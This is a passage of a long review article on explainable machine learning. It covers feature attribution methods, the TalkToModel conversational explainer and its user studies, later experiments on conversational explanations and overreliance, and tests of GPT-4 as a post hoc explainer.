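# Language models as explainers: TalkToModel and related work from Harvard's AI4LIFE group

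## Why did practitioners want explanations they could question?

Explainable machine learning is the field that tries to tell people why a trained model made a particular prediction. The explanation is usually a chart with one bar for each input to the model, and longer bars mark the inputs that counted for more. Large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text, could change this in several ways. People can use them to question another model in plain English or to write the explanation, and researchers can add explanations to a language model's prompt in the hope of better answers.

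Himabindu Lakkaraju's AI4LIFE group at Harvard worked on four related papers, often with Dylan Slack and Sameer Singh of UC Irvine as co-authors. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, February 2022) reported interviews with doctors and policy researchers. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, July 2022) presented the system the group built next. In May 2023, *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* introduced a method named AMPLIFY. *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* followed in October, and Lakkaraju's CV lists it under its later title, *In-context Explainers*.

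### Explaining one prediction

A model might use a patient's glucose level, body mass index (BMI) and age to predict an 80% probability of diabetes. If the model is a deep neural network, nobody can tell why by reading its millions of internal numbers. A post hoc explanation is an account of such a prediction, computed after the model has been built. The common kind is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature's influence on the prediction. Here, glucose might get a large positive score, BMI a smaller positive one, and age a slightly negative one. In an interview for *Community Perspective*, a series from the AI2050 research fellowship programme, Lakkaraju said doctors and loan officers would want such an explanation because they remain accountable for the decision, the model is sometimes wrong, and they are better placed to overrule it if they know which factors drove the output.

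Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, one of the two best-known attribution methods, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Singh also co-wrote the TalkToModel paper). LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it does need to run the model many times. The paper illustrates the method with a flu diagnosis, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may curve so sharply, even close to the patient, that no linear explanation is faithful to it.

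*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction over all patients, reveals one patient's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected prediction. Because the credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages over every possible order (six for three features). The scores add up exactly to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average.

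Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. The plain gradient is a slope that measures how fast the output changes when glucose rises by a tiny amount and every other input stays the same. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates a known failure of slopes with a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit, even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1. The paper's remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input.

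These methods can disagree even on a model simple enough to write down. Suppose the diabetes score is a weighted sum of the three features. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value is the weight times the patient's distance from the average, while the gradient is just the weight. With invented numbers:

| Feature | Weight (the gradient) | Patient's distance from average | SHAP value |
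|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 0.010 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Glucose | 0.004 | 30 | 0.120 |
| Age | 0.003 | 20 | 0.060 |

The gradient ranks BMI first and SHAP ranks it last, but neither is wrong. The gradient ranks it first because one more unit of BMI would raise the score more than one more unit of any other feature. SHAP ranks it last because this patient has an ordinary BMI and stands out for glucose instead. Sometimes methods disagree without such a clear difference in meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which change from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to the first input, while the Shapley method splits it evenly between the two. The researchers call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

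In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) of AI4LIFE proved that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple model to the complicated one. The methods differ only in which neighbourhood of the input they fit it over and how they measure the error. They also proved that an explanation that fits well over one neighbourhood must fit badly over some other, unless the model being explained is itself simple. So it makes no sense to look for the best explanation without first choosing a neighbourhood.

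For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods conflict over the same prediction. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists online. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

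### Faithfulness, and one way to test it

Those data scientists had no way to tell which explanation was more faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it. Lakkaraju gives an example from language models in the AI2050 interview. Doctors found the models' stated reasons convincing, but changing the features named in those reasons did not change the output.

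TalkToModel uses a perturbation test to measure how faithful an explanation is to the model. If an explanation has correctly identified the important features, changing those features should change the prediction a lot. TalkToModel adds small random noise to the top-ranked feature many times and records the average absolute change in the prediction. It then does the same for the top two features together, the top three, and so on through half of the features, and adds up the averages. A higher total means a more faithful ranking.

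Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Near one patient, let the model behave like

f = 0.5 + 0.6a + 0.4b + 0.2c + 0d

with all four features on the same scale. Half of four is two, so the test covers the top one and the top two. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05, the value Slack and colleagues use. A Gaussian quantity with mean zero and standard deviation s has an average absolute size of about 0.798s.

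Suppose an explanation correctly ranks a first and b second. Noise in a alone moves f with a standard deviation of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.030, an average change of 0.0239. Noise in a and b together moves it with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.0361, an average change of 0.0288. The total is about 0.053. Suppose another explanation ranks c first and a second. Noise in c alone changes f by 0.0080 on average, and noise in c and a together changes it by 0.0252, for a total of about 0.033. The test therefore scores the correct explanation well above the other.

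The same calculations also give some odd results, though. An explanation with the right two features in the wrong order (b, then a) scores 0.045, while one that puts a first but replaces b with c scores 0.049, so the test penalizes a swap more than an omission. It also ranks features by the size of their scores and ignores the sign. An explanation in which a *lowers* the risk would get the same 0.053 as the correct one, yet most of the people in the interviews below said they look at the sign.

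In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues raised a more general worry about tests of this kind. An altered input may be unlike anything the model met in training, so the prediction may change because the input is strange, regardless of how important the feature is. Using small amounts of noise reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the worked example, the answer could be checked against the formula, but a real black box offers no formula, so researchers rely on proxies like this test, which can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring faithfulness, still calls it an open validation problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further, arguing that a single explanation of a single prediction by a complex model supports no definite conclusion about the model, unless one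 can also assume that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs.

### What 26 users asked for

The people Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed for the dialogue study had run into these problems, mostly without knowing the theory. Each of the 26 interviews lasted half an hour. Fourteen of the participants were doctors who also did research, and used explanations to understand models that diagnose conditions from diabetes to rare cancers. The other twelve were policy researchers working with models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used methods like LIME and SHAP in their work, ten of them for a year or less. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME. None understood how any other method worked, so people were reading SHAP charts without knowing what a SHAP value is.

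All 26 practitioners liked that the tools gave them some understanding of deep models, and 21 liked seeing which features pushed a prediction up or down. But 25 disliked that they could not have a conversation with the explanation, 24 that they could not follow up on it, and 23 that they could not ask their own questions. Twenty-four disliked having no measure of the explanation's accuracy. One said, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" and described constantly worrying about relying on a wrong explanation or discarding a good one. Twenty-one also wanted explanations for groups of patients or applicants, but the tools mostly handled one case at a time.

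Of the 26 practitioners, 24 agreed that a dialogue system should not require them to learn and write commands, and 24 agreed that it should state how accurate its explanations are. Twenty-three wanted it to keep track of context so that they could ask follow-up questions, and 21 wanted answers in real time. Only 17 wanted the system to pick the explanation method. Many imagined treating the model as a colleague they could ask about the reasons for a diagnosis.

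From this Lakkaraju and colleagues drew five design principles:

1. The system should understand a continuing series of requests and match each to a suitable explanation.
2. Its responses should be informative and put in context.
3. Each explanation should come with a reliable indication of confidence.
4. Users should have to write little or no code.
5. The system should interpret each question in light of the conversation so far.

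Most of this is interface work, but no interface can supply the third principle, a statement of confidence. That statement is only as good as the faithfulness measure behind it, and the paper acknowledges that there are few metrics for the quality of an explanation. Dialogue therefore addresses one of the two main complaints, the lack of interaction, but does little about the other, the lack of accuracy estimates. Letting the system choose the explanation method spares users a choice most of them weren't equipped to make, but it can also hide from them that another method would have ranked a different feature first.

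The paper also warns that letting a language model write the replies, the most obvious way to build such a system, produces text that is unpredictable, often loses track of context, and can be incorrect or even offensive. Where that is unacceptable, designers may need scripted responses, which are laborious to write and less flexible in a long conversation. This warning is slightly at odds with the paper's own roadmap, which suggests training a generative model to produce factually correct replies.

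### How far the interviews go

The near-unanimity deserves some suspicion. The paper does not describe how the researchers recruited participants or how they derived counts from half-hour interviews. It seems unlikely that 25 of 26 people would say, unprompted, that they disliked being unable to converse with a feature attribution. It seems more likely that they agreed when the interviewer suggested it, though the paper doesn't make this clear. The paper also gives the number of people who wanted dialogue as both 24 and 25. Probably 24 raised the idea themselves when asked what explanations lacked, and one more agreed when the interviewer offered a choice between a single explanation and an interactive one. The discrepancy is harmless, but it shows how much answers can depend on the wording of a question.

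Everyone in the sample already used these tools. The sample left out people who had tried LIME and given up on it, or who never saw the point, and they might have had different complaints. The abstract of a 2023 workshop talk on the project, *Explanations*, later described a survey of domain experts meant to find out "why they do not use explanation techniques". This appears to be the same study. If so, the description is inaccurate, because everyone surveyed used such techniques regularly.

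The participants were judging an imagined system, since none existed for them to try. The paper illustrates the idea with a mock conversation about lung cancer risk, in which the system handles every question well and even runs an extra check when the user sounds surprised. One participant said that dialogue would "totally revolutionize how medical science uses ML". This is good evidence of enthusiasm for the idea, but people asked to imagine a knowledgeable colleague will naturally imagine one who gives correct answers.

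Practitioners probably did want explanations they could question, and others have since taken up the idea. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, complain that researchers still study explanations as static objects although people now meet them in conversation. But the interviews are evidence only of demand. Nobody interviewed used a dialogue to reach a decision, so there were no decisions to check for correctness. Easier access to explanations could just as well do harm, since the paper's review of earlier work mentions findings that data scientists trust explanations too much or misuse them. Showing a benefit would require a working system and questions with known answers.

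## How does TalkToModel work, and does it help people understand a model?

The group built TalkToModel after the interviews. A user types a question about a trained model, and a language model translates it into a formal command, which Slack and colleagues call a parse. Ordinary code then runs the parse and inserts the result into a sentence that the researchers wrote in advance. The language model cannot make up an explanation because it does not write one, but it can still mistranslate the question.

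### Following one question

Suppose a doctor asks about the diabetes model, "What if we increased BMI by 10 for patients over 30?" Before anyone can ask this, TalkToModel needs a grammar, which is a set of rules defining every parse it will accept. Most of the rules are the same for every dataset, but the feature names come from the dataset in use. With the diabetes data a parse can mention age, glucose or BMI, and with a dataset that held only age and income it could mention only those two. Numbers for features like these come from the question itself, so here the parse can use only 30 and 10. It would look roughly like this:

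`filter age greater than 30 and change bmi increase 10 and predict`

Slack and colleagues made the parses resemble English on purpose, because they found that this considerably improved the translation.

The translator is T5, a language model that is small by current standards. Slack and colleagues fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on questions paired with their parses. A hospital with a new dataset won't have thousands of such pairs, so TalkToModel generates them. The researchers wrote 687 templates, such as a request to explain the predictions for data where some feature is greater than some number. The system fills the blanks with feature names and values from the dataset, which typically yields 20,000 to 40,000 pairs.

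T5 writes a parse one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the system uses guided decoding, which sets the probability of any ungrammatical token to zero. This guarantees that the parse will run, but not that it is correct. A parse that selected patients over 10 and raised their BMI by 30 would be just as grammatical, but it would answer a question the doctor hadn't asked.

If the translation is right, `filter` keeps the patients over 30, `change` adds 10 to each one's BMI, and `predict` runs the diabetes model on the altered records. In the example conversation that Slack and colleagues published, the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the over-30s with their original BMI and 69.9% with the increase. The reply restates the conditions (age greater than 30, BMI increased by 10), so an attentive user can catch a mistranslation. The figures are exact for the model's predictions,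 but they don't mean that another 17% of these patients would become diabetic if they gained weight, since the calculation raises BMI without changing glucose.

Now the doctor asks, "Which two features matter most for them?" T5 receives only the current question, so it lacks the context to resolve "them." The grammar includes an operation called previous filter, which finds the last filter in the conversation and applies it again. If that filter was also a previous filter, the search continues further back until it has recovered all the conditions. In the published conversation, the answer for people over 30 is glucose and the pedigree function, a score for family history of diabetes. A similar operation retrieves the last thing the user asked for, which handles fragments like "and for people under 30?"

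### Choosing among explanations

The BMI question needed only predictions, but a question about which features matter most needs a feature attribution, and different methods give different results. TalkToModel computes five attributions for each patient. Four come from versions of LIME that differ in how much less they weight altered copies of the record that are further from the original. The fifth comes from KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's predictions. The system runs the perturbation test on all five and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are within 0.01 of each other, it uses the explanation whose feature ranking changes least when the patient's record changes slightly. Users can also ask for a particular method.

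Slack and colleagues checked this procedure with two measures from OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanation methods that two of them helped create. On the diabetes data, perturbing the features ranked as important in the chosen explanations gave a score of 0.107, against 0.083 for SHAP and at most 0.072 for LIME. A higher score was close to guaranteed, because the procedure picks whichever explanation does best on a very similar test. The other measure, a slightly more independent check, perturbs the features ranked as unimportant, which should hardly move the prediction. The chosen explanations also did well on this measure, scoring 0.006 against 0.020 or more for the single methods. As a side effect of the procedure, two patients in the same conversation may get explanations from different methods, so a doctor who compares them may be comparing a LIME score with a SHAP score.

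### How often is the translation right?

To test the translation, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid online workers to reword them. The datasets cover diabetes, German credit applicants and COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting reoffending. After removing bad rewordings they had between 146 and about 200 questions per dataset. They counted a parse as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The results for T5 Large, the best model overall, were:

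| Dataset | Combinations of operations seen in training | New combinations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 84.4% | 51.2% | 76.8% |
| COMPAS | 76.9% | 24.1% | 66.4% |
| German credit | 74.6% | 44.6% | 63.5% |

New combinations are clearly the weak point, though the samples are small (24.1% is 7 questions out of 29). Exact matching also counts a parse as wrong if it is worded differently from the reference, even if it would return the same answer. Still, an overall error rate of a quarter to a third is high for a system meant for doctors. The downloadable demo does worse by default because it comes with T5 Small, which got 66.8% of the diabetes questions right.

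By contrast, Slack and colleagues report that the system failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 messages in the user study described below. Participants asked simpler questions and could rephrase them. The count may also include only visible failures, which guided decoding makes rare because even a wrong parse produces an answer.

Current language models can do the translation without fine-tuning. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, describe the Explainability Assistant, which gives an off-the-shelf language model a list of 20 functions and asks it which ones to call. Templates present the results, as in TalkToModel, and the Explainability Assistant's language model never sees these results, which keeps patient data away from outside companies. On a benchmark of 343 conversational turns, the best of six models chose the right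 functions and arguments 89.8% of the time and the worst 72.0%. When the user hadn't named a patient, two of the models, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, sometimes assumed the user meant patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so.

TalkToModel handles only tables of data. According to the project's code page (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), it can discuss a random forest that predicts loan outcomes but not BERT, a language model, judging the sentiment of a text. *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to BERT-type language models. In *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), a single large language model translates the question, makes the prediction and explains it. *LLMCheckup* includes no user study. For *InterroLang*, six people tried to guess a model's predictions from its explanations. They usually succeeded, but four of the six had co-written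 the paper.

### Fifty-eight people and ten questions

Slack and colleagues tested the whole system on 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. The healthcare workers included doctors, pharmacists, dentists and medical scribes, and 43 of them had at most read about machine learning online. The people in the earlier interviews, by contrast, all used explanation tools already.

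Each participant answered five questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and five similar ones with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source tool with charts and menus. They had a tutorial on each tool, and the order was random. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the model's prediction for patient 49. Another was how many people the model wrongly predicted to have diabetes. Participants could also say that they couldn't determine the answer.

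| | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Machine-learning group, TalkToModel | Machine-learning group, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 86.2% | 74.7% | 93.9% | 73.8% |
| Correct, of those completed | 91.8% | 66.1% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Correct, of all questions | 79% | 49% | 94% | 46% |

The last row is the product of the two above it and is probably the fairest single comparison. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Over 80% of each group found TalkToModel easier to use.

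Participants were more divided on whether they would use TalkToModel again. In the abstract, Slack and colleagues report that 73% of healthcare workers would use it over existing systems and that 85% of the machine-learning group found it easier. In the machine-learning group, 53.8% (seven of 13) said they would be more likely to use it. One member of that group wrote, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself".

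Some of the accuracy gap may come from how the researchers marked the answers. Six of the ten questions are about feature importance, where the answer can depend on the attribution method. The dashboard uses SHAP, while TalkToModel might have picked LIME for the same patient. Slack and colleagues don't say how they decided the correct answers or whether the two tools agreed on them. If the answers came from TalkToModel, some dashboard answers marked wrong could be accurate readings of a SHAP chart. Marking can't explain the whole gap, since participants also gave up on about a quarter of the dashboard questions. Slack and colleagues attribute many of the errors to navigation. Nearly half of the dashboard mistakes were on two questions about an individual patient's top features, which required finding the right tab, switching to the right patient and reading off a ranking.

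A bigger limitation is that all ten questions were about facts concerning one model. A participant could correctly report that glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for patient 49 without knowing whether that prediction was right. The question about wrong predictions required only a count. The healthcare workers' trust in TalkToModel rose over the session, but the study could not show whether the increase was justified. Slack and colleagues warn that easier access could create a false sense of trust.

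### Does it lead to better decisions?

For *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju had 306 people judge ten loan applications each, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. One group saw only the recommendation. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a chat operated with buttons, a version of that chat that prompted them to compare their reasons with the AI's, or a free-form chat with an agent running on GPT-4.

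The main concern was overreliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. The first column of figures in the table shows how often people kept a correct answer when the AI disagreed, so a lower figure means more overreliance.

| Explanations | Kept own answer when it was right and the AI wrong | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
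| None | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Button chat | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Button chat with prompts | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 agent | 11% | 48% | 63% |

All the explanation interfaces made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer. This effect was significantly larger with the GPT-4 agent than with the dashboard, but not with the button chats. The people who used the agent were also the worst at identifying which features the AI relied on, even though they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, against 34 for the dashboard group. He and colleagues added the agent as a follow-up, after registering their hypotheses for the other groups. Accuracy hardly changed, and did not differ significantly between groups. Relying on the AI was reasonable overall, because it was better at the task than the average participant, but no group matched the 70% they would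 have scored by copying its answers.

He and colleagues write in their abstract that chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the differences were slight and none was significant. They suspect that explanations give people an illusion of understanding, and they found that participants who felt they understood the system also relied on it more. An illusion could explain that link, but it could also arise because trusting people give higher ratings and follow more advice. He and colleagues did find that a general tendency to trust was associated with both.

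*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat helps people notice a model's mistakes. The researchers deliberately trained a model of hourly bike rentals on too little data, so that it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants saw the model's predictions and plots of how each feature affected them. Half could also question an assistant based on a language model, and the other half had a fixed set of written questions and answers. After 16 practice cases with feedback, the researchers took away both kinds of help and tested what participants had learned.

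The assistant made no significant difference to anything Kruschel and colleagues measured. Participants who used it got 50% of the questions about the model right and located 34% of its weak spots, compared with 47% and 31% for those given written guidance. Their own rental forecasts were off by an average of 100.7 rentals, compared with 97.9. Both groups beat the model, which was off by 120.6, but they may have done so by using common sense about cycling. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change the results much. However, their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in forecast error that runs from about 10 rentals better with the assistant to about 15 worse, so a modest benefit is still possible. Participants also made little use of the help they had, so the results partly reflect how little people used the assistant.

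The newest comparison, by Barbu and colleagues, tested the chat-based Explainability Assistant against explainerdashboard, using the same heart disease model and explanation methods for both. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but discarded five whose answers suggested they had used AI or taken part only for the money. The remaining five rated the chat higher for ease, clarity and their own understanding, by a median of two points on a five-point scale, but no higher for trust or future use. All three who gave interviews wanted a single tool with both a chat and a dashboard. When asked what model was making the predictions, one participant named the language model running the chat rather than the heart disease model.

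Five people are too few to support firm conclusions, but one result closely matches the earlier study. When asked which feature contributed most to a particular patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly using the chat. Using the dashboard, all five named the feature that matters most across all patients.

### Why the results differ

TalkToModel did best on questions whose answers were already in the tool but hard to get to. Chat helps with this because the user can name a patient and get an answer about that patient. The people judging loans could find the explanations easily enough, but they had to decide whether the advice was right, and an attribution for a wrong prediction can look much like one for a right prediction. To spot the error, a person usually needs information the model lacks, such as the fact that strong wind keeps cyclists at home.

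The studies also compared chat with different alternatives. Slack and colleagues and Barbu and colleagues both used explainerdashboard, so their shared result may partly reflect the layout of that one product, which shows rankings for one patient and for all patients side by side. In the bike study, the comparison group already had the plots and written answers to the questions people had asked in trial runs, so an assistant could add much less. Kruschel and colleagues also removed the assistant before the test, whereas participants in the TalkToModel study could use theirs throughout and so had little reason to remember facts they could quickly look up.

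None of these later experiments tested TalkToModel's combination of typed questions and templated answers on real decisions. The button chats in the loan study had scripted replies but didn't let people type questions. The GPT-4 agent let them type, but it also wrote the replies, so the extra overreliance could come from the free conversation, the fluent prose, or both. The Explainability Assistant has the same combination as TalkToModel, but its five users were mostly looking things up. To separate the two causes, researchers could let everyone type questions about the same loan applications, then give half the participants templated answers and the other half answers written by a language model.

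## Can a language model explain another model's predictions?

In TalkToModel, LIME and SHAP compute the explanations, and the language model only translates the user's question. In *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) gave the language model the harder job of identifying which features drove another model's prediction. They report in the abstract that it performs on par with the best existing methods.

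Explaining another model's predictions is different from explaining one's own answers, which chatbots are often asked to do. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that asking a chatbot to explain its answer only runs the language model again, and that the new run has no access to the process that produced the answer. Sarkar calls the results "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to explain. This objection doesn't directly apply to explaining another model, since the prompt can include evidence of how that model behaves. Experiments are needed to test whether a language model uses this evidence well.

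### Sixteen altered inputs

Kroeger and colleagues begin as LIME does, by running the target model (the one that needs explaining) on slightly altered copies of one input, 10,000 in this case. Instead of fitting a linear model to the results, they pick 16 copies, with a balanced mix of the two predicted classes, and put them in a prompt. Here is one of their prompts, shortened and reworded, for a dataset about blood donors with four features:

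```
A model sorts inputs into two classes using features A to D.
Each line shows how one input changed and how the output changed.
```

A +0.26   B -0.04   C -0.29   D +0.04   output 0
A -0.30   B -0.05   C +0.23   D +0.16   output 1
A +0.37   B +0.17   C -0.07   D +0.01   output 0
A -0.38   B +0.21   C  0.00   D -0.03   output 1
(12 more lines)

Which features matter most? Give your reasoning, then rank
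all four on the last line.
```

This approach is called perturbation-based in-context learning (P-ICL). In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, without retraining. Letters replace the real feature names, so the language model can't use general knowledge about blood donors and has to find the pattern in the numbers.

For this prompt, the language model gave the correct ranking, A, C, B, D. In its written reasoning, it described A and C as clearly linked to the output, and B and D as less clearly linked. It gave no reason for ranking A above C or B above D, so it may have ordered each pair alphabetically. In another published reply about the same dataset, the language model judged A, B and C all to be strong influences and listed them alphabetically, which wrongly placed B above C.

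PG-ICL adds step-by-step guidance to the same data. For each feature in turn, the language model has to compare the cases where the feature rose with those where it fell, score its importance from 0 to 100, and add it to a running ranking.

In explanation-based in-context learning (E-ICL), the prompt contains a few different inputs (four in the original experiments) rather than altered copies of one input. For each input, it gives the target model's prediction and the feature ranking from an existing method such as LIME. The language model must then rank the features of a new input. If this worked, it could replace explanation methods that are slow to run.

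### Scoring a ranking

The main experiments used GPT-4 to explain predictions for 100 test inputs from each dataset. The tabular results cover Blood, Recidivism (the COMPAS criminal records), Credit (credit card defaults) and Adult (personal income). Kroeger and colleagues also used reviews from Yelp, IMDb and Amazon, where the features are words. For each tabular dataset they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.

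For logistic regression, the features with the largest coefficients count as the right answer. Feature agreement is the share of an explanation's top k features that are in the true top k, in any order. Rank agreement counts only the features that are also in the right position. If the true ranking starts A, C and the explanation starts C, A, then for k = 2 the feature agreement is 1 and the rank agreement is 0.

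A neural network has no such list of coefficients, so Kroeger and colleagues use the two OpenXAI measures that Slack and colleagues applied to TalkToModel's explanations. PGI, the prediction gap for important features, is the average change in predicted probability when noise alters the explanation's top k features, so higher is better. PGU is the gap for the remaining features, so lower is better. The main comparison combines the scores for k = 1, 2 and 3.

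### Is it on par with LIME?

On prediction gaps, PG-ICL comes close to LIME and the plain gradient. For the Recidivism neural network, its PGI was 0.146, against 0.149 for LIME and 0.092 for a random ranking. On Credit and Adult, it scored 0.165 and 0.208, against 0.173 and 0.228 for the plain gradient. Its Blood score of 0.104 is also close to LIME's 0.116, but a random ranking scored 0.090, so PG-ICL achieved only about half of LIME's improvement over random.

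The logistic regression results leave more of a gap:

| Dataset (number of features) | PG-ICL, feature agreement | PG-ICL, rank agreement | LIME, rank agreement | SHAP, rank agreement | Random, rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood (4) | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Recidivism (6) | 0.76 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Credit (10) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Adult (13) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

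LIME's feature agreement must be at least as high as its rank agreement, so it is close to 1 throughout, while PG-ICL's ranges from 0.65 to 0.88. GPT-4 clearly extracted some information from the 16 lines, but it did not match LIME.

The results for the single most important feature are more erratic. The table shows how often each method named it correctly for logistic regression:

| Method | Recidivism | Adult | Credit | Blood |
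|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-ICL | 1% | 72% | 100% | 99% |
| PG-ICL | 27% | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| LIME | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| SHAP | 21% | 2% | 27% | 70% |
| Random | 13% | 6% | 7% | 19% |

On Recidivism, P-ICL did far worse than guessing. Kroeger and colleagues attribute this to two features with almost identical coefficients, which the language model listed in alphabetical order. The mistake is minor, since the two features matter almost equally and the language model generally had both in its top two. But alphabetical ordering can also produce correct answers, and the top feature on Blood is A, so the 99% score there is somewhat suspect. Assigning letters to features at random for each prompt would remove the problem.

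According to the abstract of the October 2023 version, language models identified the most important feature with 72.19% accuracy across four datasets and two kinds of model. But the figure comes only from logistic regression, the one kind for which the right answer is known, and it averages scores that range from almost zero to almost perfect.

Kroeger and colleagues varied the number of altered inputs in the prompt from 4 to 64. LIME improved with more inputs, but the language model's agreement with the coefficients had dropped by 64. They suspect that the model struggled with long prompts or tended not to analyse them, since the number of usable replies also fell. Even with a prompt of normal length, one reply about the Adult data called any conclusion "purely speculative" and then guessed that the top five features were D, F, G, J and K. The true top five were D, C, I, E and F.

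GPT-4 had only sixteen yes-or-no outputs from which to rank 13 features, which is little evidence, and LIME also does worse with only 16 samples. Kroeger and colleagues report that GPT-4 beat this restricted LIME on the tabular neural networks. On the IMDb reviews, PGI was 0.332 for P-ICL, 0.359 for LIME with 16 samples and 0.486 for ordinary LIME, with random choice at 0.291. GPT-4 therefore roughly matched the restricted LIME there but not ordinary LIME. The prompt also saves little computation, because picking a balanced set of 16 requires the target model's predictions for many more copies than that.

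### What counts as the right answer?

PG-ICL beats SHAP in every row of the agreement table, but the comparison is biased against SHAP. SHAP can order features differently from the coefficients without being wrong, as in the diabetes example, where it ranked BMI last although BMI had the largest weight. The agreement measures count every such difference as an error.

This would explain why SHAP identified Adult's top feature only 2% of the time, less often than random guessing. A method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value also scored 2%. Prediction gaps also favor the features with the largest coefficients, because equal noise in every feature changes a linear model's output most through those features. Kroeger and colleagues conclude that language models consistently outperform SHAP, but this result mostly reflects the fact that P-ICL and PG-ICL prompts are about small changes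 near one input, which is also what the coefficients measure.

E-ICL has a different problem. If p is the probability that a logistic regression predicts, and w is the coefficient of some feature, then the gradient for that feature is

p(1 − p) × w

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so it can't affect their order, and the gradient method ranks the features identically for every input. A prompt with four of these explanations therefore shows the same ranking four times. The language model can get a nearly perfect score by copying that ranking, without learning anything about how predictions relate to inputs.

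The published scores fit this account. When GPT-4 imitated the gradient method on Recidivism, its rank agreement was 0.990. On Adult it was 0.801 with a standard error of 0.001, so the score barely changed from person to person, as we would expect if GPT-4 kept repeating one slightly faulty list. SHAP's rankings do change from person to person, so they would be a better test of imitation. But Kroeger and colleagues scored the imitations of SHAP against the coefficients too. On Adult the imitation scored 0.069 and SHAP itself scored 0.107, but these scores don't show whether GPT-4 had learned to do what SHAP does. Comparing each imitation with SHAP's own ranking for the same person would show that.

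Neural networks are a fairer test of E-ICL because their gradients can rank features differently for different inputs. The imitated explanations did well on these networks, with a PGI of 0.230 on the Adult dataset against 0.234 for the real gradient method. But if a network behaves almost linearly, a single feature ranking could work for nearly every input.

### Real feature names, but no altered inputs

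Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) more or less reversed this arrangement in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. They trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict consumer loan defaults from 24 features. They then gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a borrower's details, with the real feature names, and the predicted probability of default, and asked which four features contributed most to the prediction. The prompts contained no altered inputs. Some included two worked examples, for the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk.

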